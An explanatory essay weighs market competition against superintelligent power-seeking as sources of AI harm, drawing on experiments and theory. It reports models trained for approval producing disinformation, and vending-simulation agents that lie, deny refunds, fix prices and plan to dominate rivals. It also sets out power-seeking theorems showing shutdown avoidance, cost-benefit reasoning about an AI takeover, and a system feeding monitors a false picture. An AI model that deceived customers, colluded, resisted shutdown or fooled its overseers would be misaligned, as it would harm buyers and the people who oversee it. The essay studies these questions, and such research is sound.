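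The theorem holds for one robot with one incomplete goal and no competitor, so it supports the superintelligence account at least as well as the competition account. Competition matters more for the remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain if the robot leaves the unmentioned features alone. The person can also gain by regularly revising the goal to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A monopolist in the example could use the second remedy and stop at a quality of 5. If a seller with rivals stopped there, a competitor could offer 6 and take the customers, who see only quality.

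The theorem describes what happens in the long run, and real companies may stop well before the damage begins. But a proxy can fail even when it includes everything that matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but must wait a very long time before it can earn another. If the proxy also gives even a small reward for an intermediate step, the system can do best by staying at that step. For example, a sales agent that gets a small bonus for every minute of conversation might keep customers talking and never sell them anything.

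### Competing for sales, votes and likes

The most direct test of the argument is *Moloch's Bargain*, which El and Zou presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay that uses the ancient god Moloch as a name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. El and Zou had models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles.

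In each setting, they trained the two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 items and tested them on another 1,024. For each item, a model twice wrote out some reasoning and then a message. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played the audience of twenty, many of them fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method used only the winning messages and the reasoning behind them, while the other, called text feedback, also had the model predict the audience's thoughts.

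A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harm. It looked for sales pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, charged populist language such as "take back", and posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts. It counted any figure as disinformation if it did not appear in the source text. People checked 20 of its verdicts on each measure and agreed with 16 on encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts and 18 on each of the others.

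The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind of harm. The last column shows how often the audience chose the trained model over the untrained one, in percentage points above 50%, for the two methods in turn.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | With text feedback | Gain in share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
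| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 6.3 / 5.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 4.2 / 4.9 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | 4.2 / 4.9 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 5.4 / 7.5 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | 2.8 / 2.4 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 5.4 / 7.5 |
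| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 2.8 / 2.4 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. The share of posts containing invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts per hundred. Llama's posts also gained engagement, but their disinformation fell. For elections, the paper's summary pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, although that Qwen model gained only 2.4 points.

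The measure of disinformation also counts small errors that are much less serious than a campaign of lies. In one example, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The evidence that competing for approval produces populism and misrepresentation in sales is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces every sort of harm.

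The false claims probably don't explain most of the extra sales. Even if every misleading pitch that Llama wrote after text feedback had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, a seller could remove the falsehoods and keep most of the gain. The falsehoods would then be more a by-product of careless training than something necessary for the higher sales. This argument is weaker for populism, because about a quarter of the campaign statements contained it.

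### Rivalry or approval?

Despite the title, the training involved no rival that could respond to the model's tactics. The same model wrote both messages in each pair, much as a monopolist might test two versions of an advertisement. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the drift could come from retraining a model on its own writing. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for harm from training on approval than for harm from competition. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval face a related problem called sycophancy, in which the chatbot tells people what they want to hear.

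Competition could still explain why a seller uses such training and can't easily stop. Suppose two sellers using the untrained Llama model share 1,000 sales equally. If one adopts text feedback, it will make about 559 sales and the other 441. If the other then adopts it too, they will presumably return to 500 each, but both will make more false claims than before. Whichever seller then gave up the training first would lose about 59 sales.

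A seller could avoid this problem by filtering out the false claims, if they really contribute little to sales. Real customers might also punish sellers for them. A buyer could discover that a watch case wasn't silicone when it arrived, but the judges in El and Zou's study never received the product. El and Zou also note that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims.

### Rival agents in business

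Agents that run simulated businesses offer a better test of rivalry, because their competitors respond to them. In Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version of Andon Labs' vending test, agents (usually four) sell to the same customers for a simulated year and can email, pay and trade with one another. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents from 20 of these simulated years, involving 13 models. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that the sender made a false factual claim, manipulated or threatened the recipient, or proposed fixing prices, and they found such emails in every simulated year.

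About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Agents low on stock also had higher odds, although that result weakened when other models classified the emails. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but the study had too little revenue data to rule one out.

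Some of this misconduct looks deliberate and some careless. The Harvard researcher Eugene Soltes, who studied the same test with Harper Jung, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) that the misconduct "was not an accident". In one case, three agents named their price cartel the Bay Street Triumvirate, and when one caught another undercutting the agreed prices, it called this a "declaration of war". But when Li and colleagues read summaries of the sender's reasoning for the 218 misaligned emails that had them, only 33 confirmed a bad intention, mostly in cases of collusion. The summaries did not confirm one for any of the 131 false factual claims, though they may leave out the model's actual reasoning. Still, agents made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked in their own bank records, and in 73% of these cases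 they had looked at those records within the past simulated day. A test that scores only the final bank balance gives an agent little reason to get such facts right for somebody else's benefit.

Instructions can also put pressure on agents. The agents that Soltes and Jung studied were told to maximise profit, but were neither encouraged to break rules nor warned against it. In Andon Labs' test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions went further and threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on that model.

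Much of the misconduct also occurs without rivals. Agents with no competitors lie to suppliers, and an agent can deny refunds without a competitor. Some of the agents in the Harvard study began refusing refund requests without reading them, because the test charged them for the text they generated while thinking. Price cartels and broken truces do require rivals. A good test of competition's effect would give the same model the same job with and without competitors and count how often it misbehaved. Li and colleagues compared profit this way, but not misconduct. On average, the models earned $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 alone.

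### Fixing prices

Collusion is an awkward case for the competition account, because the agents harm customers by agreeing not to compete. They form a cartel in pursuit of profit, and rivalry tends to break it. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when all of them were paying $1.50, and then cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In one July round, according to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

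Economists have a standard condition for when a cartel can last. Suppose that sellers keep to an agreed price until somebody undercuts it, and then compete for ever. Let *c* be a seller's daily profit under the agreement, *d* its profit on the day it undercuts the others, and *n* its daily profit afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the agreement pays if

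δ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *n*).

In a simple example, three machines together sell 30 bottles a day, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20 that day, but a price war then leaves every machine with no profit. The cartel can last if δ, the weight a machine gives to the next day's profit relative to today's, is at least 0.66. With five machines, each one's share of the cartel's daily profit falls to $3.90, and δ must be at least 0.80. A cartel is therefore harder to keep together when it has more sellers or when a seller cares little about the future.

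Language models largely behave as this reasoning predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly without talking to one another. Two patient agents, told to maximise long-run profit, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price. When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When both agents were patient but only one had full data on past prices, they were 7% above it.

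With three patient agents, prices rose to 36% above the competitive level, which would not be expected from the simple condition. The increase was 11% with four agents and only 3% with five. Mixing a large model with a smaller one did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

The problem also occurs outside shops and language models. Fortune (2025) reports a study from the Wharton School and Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI trading agents colluded in simulated financial markets.

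If incentives cause the harm, changing them should work better than warning the agents against it. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested both approaches using a related DeepSeek model. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor that set prices at random lowered them further. This is good evidence that incentives cause the harm, as the competition account claims, at least where the harm is as easy to measure as a price.

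### Capitalism or any kind of rivalry?

In El and Zou's experiment, competing for votes was enough to make models drift towards populism, even though the elections involved no buyers or profits. Outside the laboratory, competition can also reward harmful behaviour without a market, and states provide the hardest cases to explain for anyone who blames capitalism in particular.

Rewarding people for beating targets based on a bad proxy can cause harm even without a free market. The Soviet whaling industry had no shareholders, but planners set targets for gross output and crews earned bonuses for beating them. In the decades after the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere, though the country had little use for much of the catch, and reported fewer than 3,000.

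Military competition adds pressure because no side can safely ignore its rival. By the mid-1980s, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and each side could cite the other's arsenal as a reason to build more. Fear of a rival can apparently drive a weapons programme even after the rival has stopped its own. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

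A defender of the anti-capitalist view could point out that private arms manufacturers lobbied for the American buildup during the arms race. But the Soviet Union also built up its weapons, and it had no private arms manufacturers. Couldry's broad definition of economic ends can cover such cases, but only because it isn't limited to capitalism.

Two imaginary reforms help separate the effects of capitalism from those of rivalry. If every country nationalised its AI companies, the profit motive would largely disappear, but governments would still race one another. If all the companies merged into a worldwide monopoly, the race would end, but the monopoly would still have reasons to deceive its customers. It could stop deceiving them without losing business to a rival, though it might not want to. Rivalry therefore explains why competitors find it hard to stop, while capitalism largely determines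 what they compete for and how much money goes into the competition. Governments can also set minimum standards for companies, as in the example with quality and honesty, but states have no comparable authority above them.

But military rivalry doesn't reward every kind of harmful goal. An army wants weapons that obey it, and a drone that attacked its own side would be a poor weapon however capable it was. Rivalry therefore favours systems that harm the enemy and disregard bystanders. Even then, an army that rarely tests its weapons may not get ones that do what it wants. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo that ran too deep and often failed to explode, because the navy had hardly ever tested it with a live warhead.

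AI systems may also be more likely than people to carry out a state's unethical orders. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people delegated tasks on which they could gain by cheating. Language models were far more likely than human agents to comply with fully unethical instructions, and specific prohibitions usually reduced this compliance without ending it. This problem differs from accidentally tuning a system towards harm, because a government that gives such orders has chosen the harm, but rivalry could encourage both.

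### Buyers who pay for safety

The argument that competition rewards harm depends on buyers ignoring that harm, but many buyers will pay to avoid harm to themselves. Airlines, for example, would lose passengers if their aircraft often crashed. If buyers in the earlier example give honesty a weight *w* relative to quality, the seller will divide its budget so that quality is 10/(1 + *w*). With *w* at one quarter, quality is 8, honesty is 2 and welfare is 2.77, the same as at the start. With *w* at one half, welfare is 3.10, not far below the best possible 3.22, so competition can leave buyers better off even if they undervalue honesty.

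A better-behaved model can also win. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena. GPT-5.5 paid refunds and told suppliers the truth, though it also took part in price cartels. Opus 4.7 denied refunds and lied to suppliers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised the result, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). He evidently thought customers would care how the model had won.

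Misconduct by Anthropic's models fell and then rose again within a few months. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 gave up most of its predecessors' misconduct, apart from some price-fixing, and earned less than Opus 4.7. Its honesty may not have caused the lower earnings, since Andon suspected that the model had reasoned at such length that it kept having to compress its memory. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in other business simulations, its successor Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

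Across the twelve models that Li and colleagues could compare, those that earned more when working alone were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails in the Arena. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Still, if misconduct reliably increased profits, we might expect the most capable business agents to use it more. The finding is therefore a serious problem for any claim that competition generally selects for dishonest AI, though less so for the claim that it does so where lies are hard to detect.

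Customers who pay for safety also mainly protect themselves. A business that runs a vending agent wants the agent to tell it the truth, but has less reason to object when the agent cheats someone else. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid shoppers only $8.54 across six Arena runs, which saved the machine's owner money at the shoppers' expense. AI developers sometimes refuse to serve a customer's interests at the expense of others. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the job on election messages but accepted the ones on sales and social media.

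Shopping assistants that work for the shop raise the same difficulty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. Some Sparky users may have already planned to buy more. A shopper who asks Sparky for a barbecue menu can tell whether the menu looks good, but not whether an assistant working for the shopper would have suggested a cheaper one.

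## Why a superintelligence might pursue harmful goals without any competitor

A shopping assistant that works for the shop may harm shoppers because somebody profits from the harm. The superintelligence account needs no such beneficiary. Its main argument has five premises:

1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals, making plans and carrying them out.
2. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a smarter system need not have better goals. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.
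3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it. This is instrumental convergence.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend.
5. People could not correct a system far more capable than themselves.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the third premise in 2008. Bostrom gave it and the orthogonality thesis their usual form in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most pessimistic version in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith was much less certain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he put the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

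Estimates can differ widely because all five premises have to hold. If each is 95% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 77% likely. If each is 80% likely, the figure is 33%. At 55% each it falls to 5%, so someone who thinks every premise is more likely than not can still consider the catastrophe improbable.

### Will capable systems pursue goals?

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that plan and have strategic awareness. A system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions whose outcomes score well on some criteria. It has strategic awareness if its model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board. A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

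He expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all require working out which actions lead to the desired result. He also thinks that training one general planner and adapting it to each job may be the most efficient way to automate many jobs. Planning could also emerge in a system that nobody designed to plan, because planning helps the system do well in training.

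Splitting the work among simpler programs might not avoid the problem. To replace a chief executive, a company could use one program to propose plans and another to predict their effect on earnings. A third could check whether a panel of people would consider the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide them into tasks. The combined system would be trying to raise earnings even though no single program was.

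Grace objects that systems can pursue goals to very different degrees. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a cleverer one might also control the windows. A far more goal-directed machine might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to do so. Buyers may well prefer such a robot, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

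A system that runs on reflexes can tidy a house because people already know how to tidy one. But people will also want things that nobody knows how to do, such as preventing all disease. A system that reliably achieved an objective like that would, almost by definition, have to find strange new ways to do it, and many of the possible ways would include acquiring resources or manipulating people. According to this reply to Grace, the danger comes from the difficulty of the objective, and whether the system has a coherent set of internal goals hardly matters.

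The reply is convincing about the need for new routes, but less so about whether they would be harmful. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Turner, Smith et al., *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, 2019). But a new route to a proof could also be unusual only in its mathematics and harm nobody. Ending disease, however, takes laboratories, money and patients, and a system could get these in ways that people would object to.

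### Can intelligence serve any goal?

The orthogonality thesis is a modest claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes it roughly as the view that a system's skill at finding means to an end does not guarantee that it has any particular final goals, meaning goals it values for their own sake. It need not care about human welfare or moral good, and it need not be averse to power.

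This leaves open which goals are likely. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for helpful answers, which presumably makes some goals far more likely than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses this point against a well-known story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it gives every living person several tumours to run medical trials on them. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

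The model's answer is evidence against the older picture of a machine that takes a badly worded instruction literally because it doesn't know what people care about. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips could give the same answer if it knew what people wanted to hear. The answer is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which holds only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But we can infer little from that thesis about how often training will produce bad ones.

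### Why most goals favour power

Omohundro and Bostrom identified several things that help with almost any goal. A system has to survive to achieve its goal. It also has to keep the goal, which is why Bostrom's paperclip machine resists reprogramming. More intelligence, better technology and more resources tend to help too. Carlsmith groups these as forms of power and suggests thinking of power as having more options. The more options a system has, the more likely one of them leads to something it prefers.

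Power-seeking makes a mistaken goal hard to contain. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but engineers would notice and fix it. The same flaw would be much more dangerous if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to take away its control of the grid.

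He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got a direct reward for touching the blocks and ramps around them, but both learned to take control of these objects. The hiders locked away ramps that were of no obvious use to them, because the seekers could use the ramps to get over their walls. The experiment illustrates resource-seeking well. But it is an awkward example for the superintelligence account because the agents had opponents, and the hiders would have had no reason to lock up the ramps if nobody had been looking for them.

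### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues showed mathematically that power can be useful without any opponent. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

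Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state, *V*\* is the total reward from the best possible behaviour, γ is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent can no longer change it.

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off for good or keep running and settle in state A or state B, and the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. The main idea of the proof is that whenever being off is best, swapping its reward with A's makes A best instead. So every goal that favours shutdown has at least one matching goal that favours staying on.

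If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the pattern gets stronger as the agent has more places to go. The power of the "off" state is always 0.5.

| Final states open to an agent that keeps running | Power of running, in the long run | Share of reward functions that favour shutdown |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% |

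Under the general theorem, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger of two sets of final states, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the scoring changes at random, avoiding the ghosts is still best under most scoring systems, because a dead player can't reach any other state.

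The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions that the agent always behaves optimally, which real systems rarely do, and that it can see the complete state of its world. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with each shuffle counted equally. But developers don't pick goals by shuffling, and someone who trains a system to accept shutdown is aiming for the 1% in the table. The theorem doesn't establish whether training can hit such a small target.

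Turner and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, writing that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power, and that nobody yet understood formally when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Even in their model, gaining power isn't always the best move. They constructed a small example in which the action that led to more power was optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it was a detour.

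Tarsney proved more general results using decision trees, which need fewer assumptions about the agent's rewards and surroundings. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is at least partly true. But he also proved that we cannot rank many options by power unless we know the agent's goals. For example, a chemistry laboratory and a seat in parliament give control over different things, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. He thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

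### When a takeover would be worth the trouble

People find money useful, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad, for instance, wants money but also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad uses this example to separate three claims that people often conflate when making the argument: that power might help a system achieve its goals, that the system might therefore pursue power, and that it might pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. The theorems are mostly about the first claim, but the superintelligence account depends on the third.

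Carlsmith answers a related objection, that many people show little interest in power, by pointing to their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes too much effort and is too unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The same reasoning explains why people, who are roughly equal in ability, rarely try to take over the world. This doesn't fully answer Thorstad's point, because picking up a cheque hurts nobody.

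Grace objects that a takeover would take enormous effort. She gives the example that ruling the universe might help her find good romance, but trying to conquer it would be a ridiculous way to go about it. She also describes a world in which superintelligent systems try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In this world, everyone buys huge amounts from Amazon and people wonder whether it is too much, but killing everybody never looks like the best strategy.

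A little algebra shows what her objection depends on. Let *V* be the value, by the system's own goals, of what it can achieve by ordinary means. Let *W* be the value of what it could achieve after a successful takeover, *F* the value if the attempt fails, and *H* the weight it gives to the harm that a takeover would do to people. If *p* is the chance of success, a takeover is worth attempting only if

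*p* > (*V* − *F*) / (*W* − *H* − *F*),

and it is never worth attempting unless *W* − *H* is greater than *V*. The table uses invented numbers and sets *F* to zero, as if people would switch off a system that tried and failed.

| Goal | Ordinary means (*V*) | After a takeover (*W*) | Weight on harm (*H*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Market share, in per cent | 60 | 100 | 0 | More than 60% |
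| Market share, in per cent | 60 | 100 | 20 | More than 75% |
| Market share, in per cent | 60 | 100 | 40 | Never worth it |
| Paperclips | 1 billion | 100 billion billion | 1 trillion | More than 1 in 100 billion |

Market share can't exceed 100%, so the system has little to gain from the attempt and much to lose. The number of paperclips has no such limit, so for a system that wants more of them, even a tiny chance of success justifies the attempt, and valuing people as much as a trillion paperclips would make almost no difference. Grace's objection therefore works well for modest, bounded goals, which include most of what people now ask AI systems to do, but much less well for unbounded ones. The phrase "within broad legality" also makes her example somewhat more persuasive, but developers would have to train the system to respect the law.

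Short deadlines also make a takeover less attractive. As Grace notes, a person who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to play better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to train systems that do. The usual reply is that a superintelligence might need less than a year to take over, in which case even a goal with a horizon of a few years would leave enough time.

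If a system is so superior that *p*, the probability that a takeover succeeds, is close to 1, the risk of failure becomes negligible. Even a market-share maximiser would then gain from a takeover unless it gave enough weight to the harm. The safety of a superintelligence would therefore depend heavily on whether training could make it care enough about that harm.

### Whether training could instil the right goals

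Training can go wrong in two ways that researchers have demonstrated in very simple systems. One is that they reward the wrong thing. In an example from Thorstad, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on end instead. The other is that the reward may be right, but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, and so do not get to choose what the systems end up wanting.

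Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned but would not be dangerous. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or values something else so much that it outweighs any concern for people, as with the paperclips in the table. He expects errors to shrink as systems train in a wider range of situations. Any current language model can explain why collecting keys without opening chests is a mistake.

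Grace similarly argues that an AI system that learned its values from human examples might differ from a given person by no more than another human does, and that most people would accept a future shaped by somebody else's values. She compares learning values to learning what faces look like. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and a philosopher who writes down human values from memory may leave out something as important. Image generators learn from photographs and hardly ever leave out the nose, so an AI system that learns values from examples might not leave out anything that important either.

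She is partly right. Suppose a system's score for every outcome is within ε of the human score. Then the outcome it scores highest can be at most 2ε worse, by human standards, than the best one available, because the system may overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the better one by ε. If the error is small for every outcome, the loss is therefore small too.

But ε may be tiny in ordinary situations and enormous in a few strange ones. Suppose people reward a security system whenever the room looks safe on their monitors. The system's measure of success will match theirs on almost every day, but it may give the highest score to a day on which the system feeds the monitors a false picture. A system that searches hard for a high score is especially likely to find such cases. The comparison with faces fails in the same way. An image generator can produce a typical face, but the picture that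 a face-detecting program scores highest is usually not a face.

This reply explains how a small flaw could have large effects, but not how often it would. Neither the simple agents nor a model's polite answer about tumours can settle the matter. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think tests in which advanced models schemed against their overseers provide better evidence.

### Intelligence and power

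Carlsmith sees a superintelligence that seeks power as different from an ordinary accident mainly because it would try to resist people's efforts to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear accident can do terrible damage, but it doesn't try to avoid the clean-up. He also notes that computers have physical advantages over brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip can run about two billion cycles a second, so machines could think far faster than people.

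The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the thing to measure is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People, they argue, get their power largely from tools. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A brilliant drug-designing system would still have to wait for clinical trial results. They conclude that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard.

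Grace uses several examples to distinguish intelligence from power. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously clever John von Neumann working on it. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

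These examples are a good argument against the view that an AI system slightly smarter than a person could quickly take over, but they are less relevant to a superintelligence. Grace herself thinks that systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could. The disagreement is partly about how far and how fast AI will progress from the first level towards the second.

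*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defends the idea of superior intelligence by comparing intelligence with size. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. The comparison shows that "far more intelligent" can be meaningful, but not that intelligence on that scale would bring power.

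Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because human teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. AI Futures Project sees no reason to assume that the best human forecasts so far mark the limit. Professional pundits might have looked unbeatable in 1980, but the researcher Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and methods for combining many people's forecasts have since beaten single forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in AI as Normal Technology that the limit was never fixed, and that better data and tools, including AI, can improve human forecasts too.

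AI Futures Project accepts that controls such as auditing and monitoring will help while AI systems are close to human ability, and will provide time to develop better methods. But a good password that keeps out ordinary criminals won't keep out a determined national intelligence agency. Even spy agencies, which have excellent computer security, worry about whether their own employees are loyal. By the same reasoning, people who could not outwit a superintelligence would need it to be on their side.

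Another objection accepts that a superintelligence would be powerful but denies that it would use its power to destroy. The philosopher Rory Svarc points out that countries often have conflicting goals and seek power without wiping one another out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries are partly held back by fear of what the other side could do to them. Such fear only restrains both sides if they are roughly equal in strength, and people might have no way to threaten a superintelligence. They concede Svarc's other point, that countries also give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. If a superintelligence gave some weight to people's welfare, it might leave them alone even though it had nothing to fear.

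Even a superintelligence that won a conflict might not kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why every such group would fail to survive. It is easier to argue that people would permanently lose control, since that could happen even if they survived and lived comfortably.

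### Where competition comes in

Three of the five premises don't depend on a market. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence would be just as true of a system built by a world government with a single laboratory and no shareholders. That government would also have to find a way to train the right goals into its system, though it could take more time.

The premise that capable systems will pursue goals depends much more on commercial incentives. Carlsmith's main reason for it is that such systems are useful, and he would be substantially reassured if simpler tools could do the same work. Governments and charities also want useful systems, so there would still be demand without a market. But a society that didn't need to match its rivals could more easily settle for a robot that tidied the house by reflex, without pursuing goals, even if it did the job a little less well.

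Commercial practices could also give AI systems stronger reasons to resist control. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that systems might come to exist in hostile conditions, with people constantly destroying them to make way for better models, taking the products of their labour and frustrating most of their goals. A system that wanted to survive would be more dangerous if it expected to be replaced soon.

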